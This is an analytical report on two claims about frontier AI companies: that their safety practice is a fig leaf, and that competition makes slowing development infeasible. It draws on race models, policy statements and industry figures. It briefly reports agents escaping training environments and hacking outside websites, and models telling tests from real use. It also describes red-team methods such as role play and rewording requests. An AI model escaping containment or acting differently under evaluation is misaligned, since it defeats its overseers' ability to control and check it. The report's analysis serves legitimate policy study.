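# Is AI safety practice a fig leaf, and does competition make slowing frontier AI infeasible?

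## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, asked for limits on their own industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law with compulsory audits and speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for a cap on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Amodei nevertheless repeated his view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

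Public debate about frontier AI companies includes two claims. The fig-leaf critique is that their safety practice mainly gives an appearance of safety and changes little about the risk or about what they build. Safety practice here means everything a developer does to reduce harm from its models: training, testing, safeguards, monitoring, security and written rules for itself. The infeasibility claim is that competition makes it impossible, or pointless, to slow or abandon development of the most capable AI. People often assert both together, or use one to answer the other, but the claims concern different facts.

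### From the training run to the release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

Staff first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They can reduce danger at this stage by filtering out harmful content, including passages that would give the model dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a network of connected units, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the network's errors. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so safety practice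 includes protecting them from theft. Before paying for pre-training, a developer can also consider whether to go ahead. Altman said in September 2026, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any training run it expects to raise capabilities sharply, setting out its reasons for proceeding and the monitoring the run needs.

Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. Developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they work on its alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. Rounds of training alternate with testing. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how evaluators give the model harmful requests and record its responses. "Red teams" try to get past its refusals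 with role play, misleading instructions and repeated questions.

The developer next builds a product around the model. It can add filters that block harmful requests and answers. It may also add software that lets the model browse the web or run code, which makes it an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The developer can then release the product to a few selected customers, open it to everyone through a website, or publish the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. For models it runs itself, the developer keeps monitoring use and issuing updates.

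In this report, a safeguard is a measure in force on a running model, such as trained refusal, a filter on requests and answers, or restricted access. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which capabilities require which protections before further training or release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

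Public release is a less important boundary than one might expect. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that agents belonging to leading developers had escaped their closed training environments that year and hacked outside websites. A filter between the product and the public does not prevent such attacks. The effect of a delay also depends on which step the developer postpones. Postponing pre-training delays the capability itself, but if a developer only withholds a finished model, its staff can still use that model for research on the next one. They can thereby move towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

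### What the fig-leaf critique alleges

Critics use "fig leaf" for at least three allegations about AI safety measures: that they do not work, that they work but do not constrain developers when following them would require a sacrifice, and that they serve some other purpose.

Whether a safety measure works is a technical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, found that attacks that draw harmful answers out of models had become harder, but that users could still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. In research that Kumari summarises, Anthropic has warned that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in a long conversation. These problems don't imply bad faith, because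 a company can spend heavily and sincerely on a measure that fails.

A measure fails to bind if the developer drops, weakens or reinterprets it once it becomes expensive. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that the company sprints from one launch to the next without the care he thinks necessary. OpenAI replied, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, concludes more broadly from Robinson's departure that written rules are worth little in a company whose staff do not share their purpose, because people determined to get round a rule will manage it. Only cases where safety and commercial interest conflicted can settle this dispute, since years of compliance with a rule that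 never conflicted with commercial interest are very weak evidence that it binds.

*Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) applied roughly that standard in September. It called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that by the end of November Anthropic had announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next pre-training run. The delay came after Legum's complaint and is the right type of evidence, but its weight depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done in those weeks.

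The allegation about purpose concerns companies' motives and what they gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the largest companies are building a "moat" against smaller competitors and giving safety as the reason. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as military use. The timing also adds to suspicion. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* noted that Amodei's November essay appeared two weeks after Anthropic's public share offering, the largest in history.

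Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all such stories are plainly false. He points out that academics with no stake in the companies report the same fears, and that several employees gave up large sums in company shares to resign and voice those fears publicly. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2013, when he had no job in technology and Anthropic did not exist. This evidence makes it very hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to sell shares. It is weaker evidence against the milder version that Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute gave in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He accepts that many of these views are "very genuinely held" but adds that the companies are commercially vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models, so they may support the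 same rules out of both conviction and commercial interest.

A company's motive doesn't settle the other two allegations, because a filter blocks the same requests whether the company installed it to please investors or out of conviction.

### When a measure is cosmetic

A safety measure is cosmetic if, without it and with everything else unchanged, the developer would have built the same systems and released the same ones at the same times, and the same people would have been harmed.

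Halden, an invented company, has just finished a model. Its safety framework requires a filter on questions about dangerous viruses before release, and the engineers need three weeks to build one. Halden's data centre will not be ready to serve customers for five weeks, so the filter changes neither the model nor the release date. In its first month, the filter blocks 1,000 requests, 980 of them from students, doctors and curious people with no harmful plans. Of the other 20 senders, 12 get their answer by rewording the question or using another company's model, and eight give up.

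The filter was cosmetic as a brake on Halden, but it made a difference in eight cases as a protection against misuse. A press release claiming 1,000 foiled attacks would exaggerate 125-fold. A critic who called the filter worthless would also be wrong, since one of those eight cases might have involved someone capable of starting an epidemic. Suppose instead that the filter falls behind schedule, a rival launches, and Halden's managers rewrite the rule so that the filter may follow within 90 days of release. In that case the rule did not bind Halden, even if the filter is excellent.

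Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a safety measure, so they have to estimate its effect indirectly. They can switch a safeguard off in a test and compare the results, compare developers that have a measure with those that lack it, or look for decisions on which safety staff and sales staff disagreed. All these methods are weakest when a measure works by influencing other companies. Amodei's case for Anthropic rests largely on such an effect, the race to the top, in which competition makes developers copy one another's better practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. He grants that there is also a race to the bottom, in which competition makes developers cut safety. He also grants that a company at the front, which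 has the most influence on others, accelerates the whole field.

A safety measure's indirect effects can also make it worse than cosmetic. In the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, said that the companies' talk of caution dissipates political will that might otherwise achieve something. If he is right, the measures that accompany such talk could raise the risk even if each works as described.

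The test also needs a fixed baseline. Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic's existence lowers overall risk. That argument compares the world with and without Anthropic, whereas the test for a cosmetic measure compares Anthropic with and without that measure, so Anthropic could pass either test and fail the other.

### Who would stop, and for how long

The meaning of the infeasibility claim depends on what is to be done and who is to do it. A slowdown reduces the speed of development, a pause stops development with the intention of resuming it, and abandonment is intended to stop it for good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting", so he can consistently ask for a slowdown and call a pause infeasible. The actor may be a single developer, all developers in one country, or all developers in the world. Unilateral restraint means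 that one developer slows or stops without any assurance that its rivals will. Joint restraint means that several developers slow or stop together, because of an agreement, a law or an expectation that the others will do the same. The table lists what someone who calls restraint infeasible would have to show for each combination of act and actor.

| Actor | Slowdown | Pause | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
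| One developer | Even a short delay costs it a position that it cannot win back | Rivals overtake it before the stop ends, and build what they would have built anyway | Other companies supply equivalent models at nearly the same date |
| All developers in one country | The government cannot hold every company to one pace, or foreign developers close the gap | The government cannot enforce a stop, or foreign developers use it to take the lead | Engineers and customers move to foreign or open-weight models |
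| All developers in the world | States cannot agree on a pace, or cannot measure it | States cannot verify a stop for as long as it lasts | States cannot keep out every newcomer, with no end date |

The objections "impossible" and "pointless" apply to different parts of this table. Any single company can stop, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would do so if it no longer believed that anyone can build AI safely. The usual objection to stopping alone is that it would achieve nothing. A worldwide stop would achieve something, but the objection is that nobody could organise it.

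Whether slowing AI is undesirable is a separate question from whether it is infeasible. Amodei gives three reasons for calling it "infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Only the first concerns competition, since the other two would apply even to a developer with no rivals.

Evidence about one cell of the table may not apply to the neighbouring cells. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If so, one leading developer can pause and remain a leading developer. It might not be able to do so for a year, because it would lose more by waiting as rivals caught up. Even if unilateral restraint fails, joint restraint might still work, because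 a company that is afraid to wait while others advance may be willing to wait if they do too. A successful joint slowdown would not show that abandonment is possible, since a permanent ban has to hold against companies that do not exist yet.

Even a feasible pause may do little good if it doesn't lower the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If developers use a pause to make later models safer, the hazard rate afterward is lower than it would have been, but if they learn nothing, the pause only postpones the danger. Amodei objected to the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

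### How the two claims interact

Strong competition would explain weak safety practice. Testing takes time, and a developer that fears a rival's launch has a reason to shorten the tests, whatever its managers believe about the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this pressure for speed among the institutional obstacles to managing risk. Anyone who accepts a strong form of the infeasibility claim should therefore expect developers to weaken or drop safety measures that put them at a competitive disadvantage, which is much of what the fig-leaf critique alleges.

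The claim "we cannot stop" can itself be a fig leaf, because it shifts responsibility from the company that builds a model to the rivals that supposedly force it to. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made a version of this charge in September 2026. He wrote that companies that truly want to slow down should do so without asking permission, and that their demand for a legal framework first could look like extortion of the public. Altman, whose statements ynet reported alongside this attack, also rejected the excuse. He said that American competitive pressure cannot justify recklessness, and that companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. Sacks's challenge is fair to a company that cites its rivals as a reason to do nothing, but less fair to one that slows down somewhat alone and asks for a law so that it can slow down further, because how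 much a company loses by slowing down depends on what the others do.

Evidence about one claim also bears on the other. A developer that cites its own costly pauses to show that its safety rules bind also shows that competition leaves it some room to slow down. A critic who dismisses every such pause as theatre gives up the best available evidence that companies are free to act differently. Both claims may be false, if the safety measures do reduce harm and developers could still go much more slowly than they do.

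Arguments and mathematical models can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions about rivals, while experiments and surveys can show how people behave and what they expect in a race. Tests can show whether safeguards work. Audits of written promises and the record of 2026 can show whether those promises are binding. The history of other technologies can show whether societies have ever held back something that others wanted, and studies of verification can show whether developers and states could keep an agreement to hold a technology back.

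## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

People who say slowing frontier AI is infeasible usually argue that if one developer slowed down, another company or country would carry on and build the same thing. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A rival is able to build the system.
2. The rival will build it if the leader stops.
3. The rival will finish about as soon as the leader would have.
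4. In the rival's hands the result will be no better, and perhaps worse.
5. Therefore the leader achieves nothing by stopping.

Amodei uses a version of this argument when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first. He had already written in his September essay that a refusal to build may simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". American officials are blunter. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that a country behind China in AI will be behind everywhere,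 so the view is bipartisan.

Amodei runs a company, while Vance and Hegseth speak for a country. The premises can be true of one and false of the other.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap is about two and a half months of progress. If either Anthropic or OpenAI closed tomorrow, the other would already have a model with the same score.

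Chinese developers are further back, but estimates of how far vary. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, in data through December 2025. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, although DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with current American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that the center probably has a political agenda. The center reports that the gap is widening, but an independent index shows it holding steady.

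Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 contains a very different estimate. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, its compilers declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The figure compares ratings on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers: 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports. The percentage means little, because such ratings have no natural zero. On the usual formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. Chinese models can be that close in popularity and still trail by many months in the programming and research that go into building the next model. Developers' own tests are mixed too. Kimi K3, which the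 Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap in score was eight points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at the average pace, so the lag depends on how it is measured. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months.

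These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer may therefore be further ahead internally than any public ranking shows.

If one leading American company declined to build a system, another could therefore almost certainly build it. Chinese developers probably could too, roughly six months to a year later.

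### Whether the rival would carry on

A rival's intentions are harder to measure. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal. Their support is weak evidence of their intentions, since none of them had yet needed to turn away a competitor's customers. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

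*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the response from China's commerce ministry. But Amodei's essay had also urged Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling, so the rejection doesn't show whether China would match a slowdown offered without those restrictions. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it wants AI capable of dominating other states. The party seemed mostly interested in particular applications, but its aims may have changed in the nearly two years since.

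The premise also treats the rival's plans as fixed, when they may depend on what the other country does. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more and so confirms the first country's fears. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, sees hope in the same dependence. Her *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) points out that if the United States would restrain its developers but for China, then China can obtain an American slowdown by offering to slow down too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would test China's intentions with an early pause, to show that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition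 allowed.

### What a four-month lead can buy

A company acting alone can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. Suppose that Halden, the invented developer from the previous section, reaches a score of 170 on 1 January, and that Tarn, its only rival, will reach 170 on 1 May. Each gains 14 points a year through its own research. If Halden now closes for good, the best score stays at 170 for four months, until Tarn begins to exceed it. Tarn reaches 184 sixteen months after Halden's closure, whereas Halden would have taken twelve. Every later advance also comes four months late. A four-month pause by Halden would have caused the same delay, because in either case Tarn's progress determines the best score from 1 May onward.

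But suppose Tarn had kept up by copying Halden, and can gain only seven points a year on its own. Tarn still reaches 170 on 1 May by learning from models Halden has already released, but then needs two more years to reach 184. The delay in reaching 184 is 16 months, and the delay is longer for higher levels.

In practice, AI companies that trail the leader do copy it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about its methods. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release alone proved the approach worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Followers also use distillation, training a model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax gathered more than 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

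Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates how much copying the leaders helps companies that trail them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation might let a follower match a leader with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Imitating published or leaked methods narrows the gap less than one might think, because richer companies imitate too, and a follower that learns a new method still needs months to train a model with it.

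The leading American companies therefore resemble the independent Tarn, and the Chinese developers are closer to the copying one, although DeepSeek has also invented methods of its own. If one American company stopped, the world would gain a few months at most. If all of them stopped, Chinese developers would probably need longer than their present lag to pass today's frontier, because they would have no one to follow, but how much longer is unknown. The stopped companies' engineers and chips might also end up with those developers.

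All this assumes a complete stop, and partial stops achieve less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training leaves smaller-scale research running. Lifland models the postponement as delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months.

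Lifland also doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead could provide, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Racing without a race

Grace accepts that developers are racing but questions whether racing serves their interests. She starts with a game in which two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit, and a player who alone has weapons takes the other's ten. In her "suicide race", if anyone builds, both players lose everything. In a third game, building destroys everything with a probability of 50%, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. These are one player's average payoffs:

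| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold off | Hold off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Hold off | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Hold off | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

A player does better to build in the arms race and to hold off in the suicide race, whatever the rival does. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each player does best by copying the other. Under the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace stresses that her numbers are invented, and the lower threshold depends heavily on them. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, a player whose rival holds off should also hold off once the chance of disaster exceeds about 8%.

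The upper threshold stays at 90% because the game assumes, as the replacement argument claims, that a rival who builds creates the same danger whether or not the player also builds. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace lists factors that the simple picture omits, including how much the danger rises when more parties speed up and how far one party's safety work protects everyone.

She adds the second of these in a more detailed model. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who works only on safety has no chance of finishing first, but half the benefit of that work reaches the rival. The player should still work only on safety, because a safer rival is worth more than the lost chance of winning. So a developer that gives up the race can still reduce the risk if its rival uses the safety research, though Grace's critics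 doubt that it would.

On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace compares AI developers to cities rushing to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses may hold treasure or hostile soldiers, and a city can't learn which is in its own horse by watching its neighbours pull theirs in.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander asks who won the races for electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors and founders grew rich, but every developed country got the technology and the balance of power barely changed. A country that trails in stealth bombers has slightly worse aircraft, whereas a country without nuclear weapons has no partial substitute. Alexander thinks AI is like stealth bombers unless, past some threshold, it improves itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes decisive overnight. Developers would then have no time to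 correct a flaw in the system's aims, so alignment matters most in the one case where winning the race does too. He objects to people who call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises safety and a decisive one when someone proposes delay.

Alexander leaves out the cases between an ordinary technology and an overnight leap. According to WPXI, the evaluation group METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. This is far slower than an overnight leap, but if the pace keeps rising, a lead of several months will matter more than it used to.

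Arbel and Tokson make a similar case about the contest with China. They argue that AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, and that customers switch between models so easily that an early leader can't count on keeping them. They doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They grant that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. The lithography exception matters here because those chips train frontier models. A country that controls them might hold its lead in AI far longer than Arbel and Tokson suggest, and could then slow down for longer without losing it.

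### The case for staying in front

If the winner of the contest can impose its will on everyone else, being second even briefly could mean losing for good. In February 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei described the AI he has in mind as a country of ten million people in a data centre, each with the ability of a Nobel laureate in any field. It would speed up science and the economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. An authoritarian government with that advantage might never have to give it up, and safety rules that let it win would leave democracies unable to make any rules.

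Amodei also argued that democracies should stay ahead so that they can slow down later. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that he proposed using export controls to hold a two-year lead over China and devoting part of that time to safety. If the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down. This is a better argument than simply saying that China would build AI anyway, but by his own 2026 figures the lead is now at most half of what he wanted.

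Mateusz breaks the wider case into four claims: AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate the world); it would be good for the United States to have it first; the United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort; and racing remains its best option after rivals react. He doubts the third most. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will on them, and it has no such superiority over China now. Arbel and Tokson add that a rival facing permanent subjugation might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, many of which would be hard to disable by hacking. These are good reasons to think decisive victory unlikely, but they don't make it negligible, and even a small chance of permanent domination would weigh heavily, as would a small chance of extinction.

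The danger from authoritarian rivals gives democracies as a group a reason not to fall behind. It does not by itself require any particular company to continue, because if Anthropic stopped, the new leader would be OpenAI or Google, which are also American. Amodei therefore needs the "race to the top" argument to justify Anthropic's own place at the front.

Amodei says a careful leader can improve its competitors in three ways: they adopt its published safety techniques, they copy practices that attract talented staff, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He adds that a company in second place can influence others in the same ways, but less strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. He considers even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate, so he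 doesn't think spreading it justifies racing to superintelligence, which Anthropic need not do if it can set an example from second place. He also suspects that some recruits cite a safety practice as their reason for joining because they want to fit in, which would lead the companies they turned down to overestimate the practice's appeal.

Amodei says that Anthropic's conduct changes what its rivals do, though it would take audits of their written rules to show how much they have copied. His claim is hard to reconcile with the argument that stopping achieves nothing, which assumes that rivals will carry on unchanged. He could answer that competitors copy what wins recruits and customers, and that stopping wins neither. That is plausible for a company that closes for good, but less so for one that pauses briefly and publicly while asking for a law that would bind everyone, since some of its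 rivals' employees and customers want such a law too.

Mowshowitz also asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If the answer is yes, Amodei's only objection to a pause is that competitors would keep building, and a good enough agreement would remove that objection. If the answer is no, he would object to an indefinite pause even if every competitor joined it.

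### From "my stopping" to "our stopping"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist opposes research on chemical and biological weapons but takes a job doing it because someone else would otherwise. In another, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the village goes just as hungry.

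In the bandit case, Glover divides up the harm, so each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of it, even if nobody could notice that share alone. The same reasoning applies to a developer that brings dangerous AI slightly closer. It doesn't settle the scientist's case, because a replacement would do the same work and the total harm would not change.

Other philosophers have questioned whether only total consequences matter. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but knows that if he refuses the job, someone more zealous will take it. Williams thought that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that adding up consequences leaves this out. Christopher Kutz later argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly take part in a joint wrong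 are accountable for it whether or not their own part made a difference. On either view, a developer that expects its product to cause a catastrophe cannot excuse itself by saying that a rival would build it anyway. But neither view implies that the developer's withdrawal would make anyone safer, and George's refusal might make matters worse.

Derek Parfit's reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) bears most directly on feasibility. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but he would have lived if neither had fired. Two AI developers can be in the same position. If either stops alone, the other builds the system, but it can still be true that nobody builds it if both stop. Judging whether both can stop requires other evidence, about agreements, verification and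 newcomers.

The calculation should also include how one company's stop affects the others. If Halden's closure raised the chance of a two-year joint slowdown from 10% to 20%, it would add 2.4 months of expected delay, more than half of the four months gained directly from removing Halden's lead. If the closure instead convinced Tarn's managers that the market was theirs, their response could reduce the expected delay.

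## Mathematical models of a race between developers

How Tarn responds when Halden stops depends on what Tarn could gain by racing alone. Two standard games from game theory cover the most important cases. In both, each company chooses to stop or race, and each cell gives Halden's payoff and then Tarn's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays best of all:

| | Tarn stops | Tarn races |
|---|---|---|
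| Halden stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Halden races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, stopping together pays better than racing alone, because the danger outweighs the prize:

| | Tarn stops | Tarn races |
|---|---|---|
| Halden stops | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Halden races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Halden does better by racing whether or not Tarn stops. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Tarn stops, and 2 instead of 1 if Tarn races. Tarn is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped. In the assurance game, Halden does best by matching Tarn, and with these payoffs it should stop if it thinks Tarn is more likely than not to stop. Grace's arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, and her version with a 50% chance of disaster is an assurance game.

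The claim that competition makes joint restraint infeasible depends on the race being a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, Halden would race even if it knew that Tarn had stopped, so promises would not hold the companies back. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, could do so. In an assurance game, the two may still race, but only because each doubts that the other will stop, so reliable information about the rival might be enough to prevent the race.

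When asked in Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei said he would prefer such a pause. Ten months later, however, Amodei called a pause undesirable. Their answers don't show which game they are in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer that everyone stop. It would be more informative to know whether either man would keep his company paused once all its rivals had stopped.

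Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, show that two companies' incentives to race depend on how large the risk is relative to the profit from further progress. When the risk is relatively low, each races whatever the other does, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if the other does. The result therefore depends on how much danger one assumes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders.

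### Safety given up for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety developers give up to win, but doesn't include the option of stopping. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. To a loser, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, which ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

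Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − 0.3. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − 0.3 to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity. The runner-up will therefore not try to overtake as long as *s* is at most 0.3/*e*. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety of up to 0.6 without being overtaken, but at an enmity of 1 it can choose only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

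Adding teams raises the chance of disaster, because the two strongest are then usually closer in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader takes as many safety precautions as it can without being overtaken, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. If the same two teams have to choose their safety levels before they know any capabilities, even their own, neither gains by reducing safety, because a small cut only slightly improves its chance of winning. A team that knows it is just behind, however, can win outright with a small cut. With five teams, not knowing capabilities helps much less, and the chance of disaster is still 60%.

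Every team in this model decides once. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, the model therefore leaves out whether developers can observe and respond to one another, which is what matters for joint restraint.

### When a developer would stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two developers that advance their technology side by side until each decides to stop for good. A developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either is still advancing, a disaster may end both developers' profits, at a hazard rate that depends on the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

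A developer that expects its rival to stand still should continue while the proportional gain in profit from further progress exceeds the hazard rate. If another month of progress would raise all future profit by 3% and carries a 2% chance of destroying it, the developer should continue. Once that chance reaches 3%, the developer should stop. But while both are racing, the rival also advances, so a developer that follows this rule overestimates its gain and goes too far.

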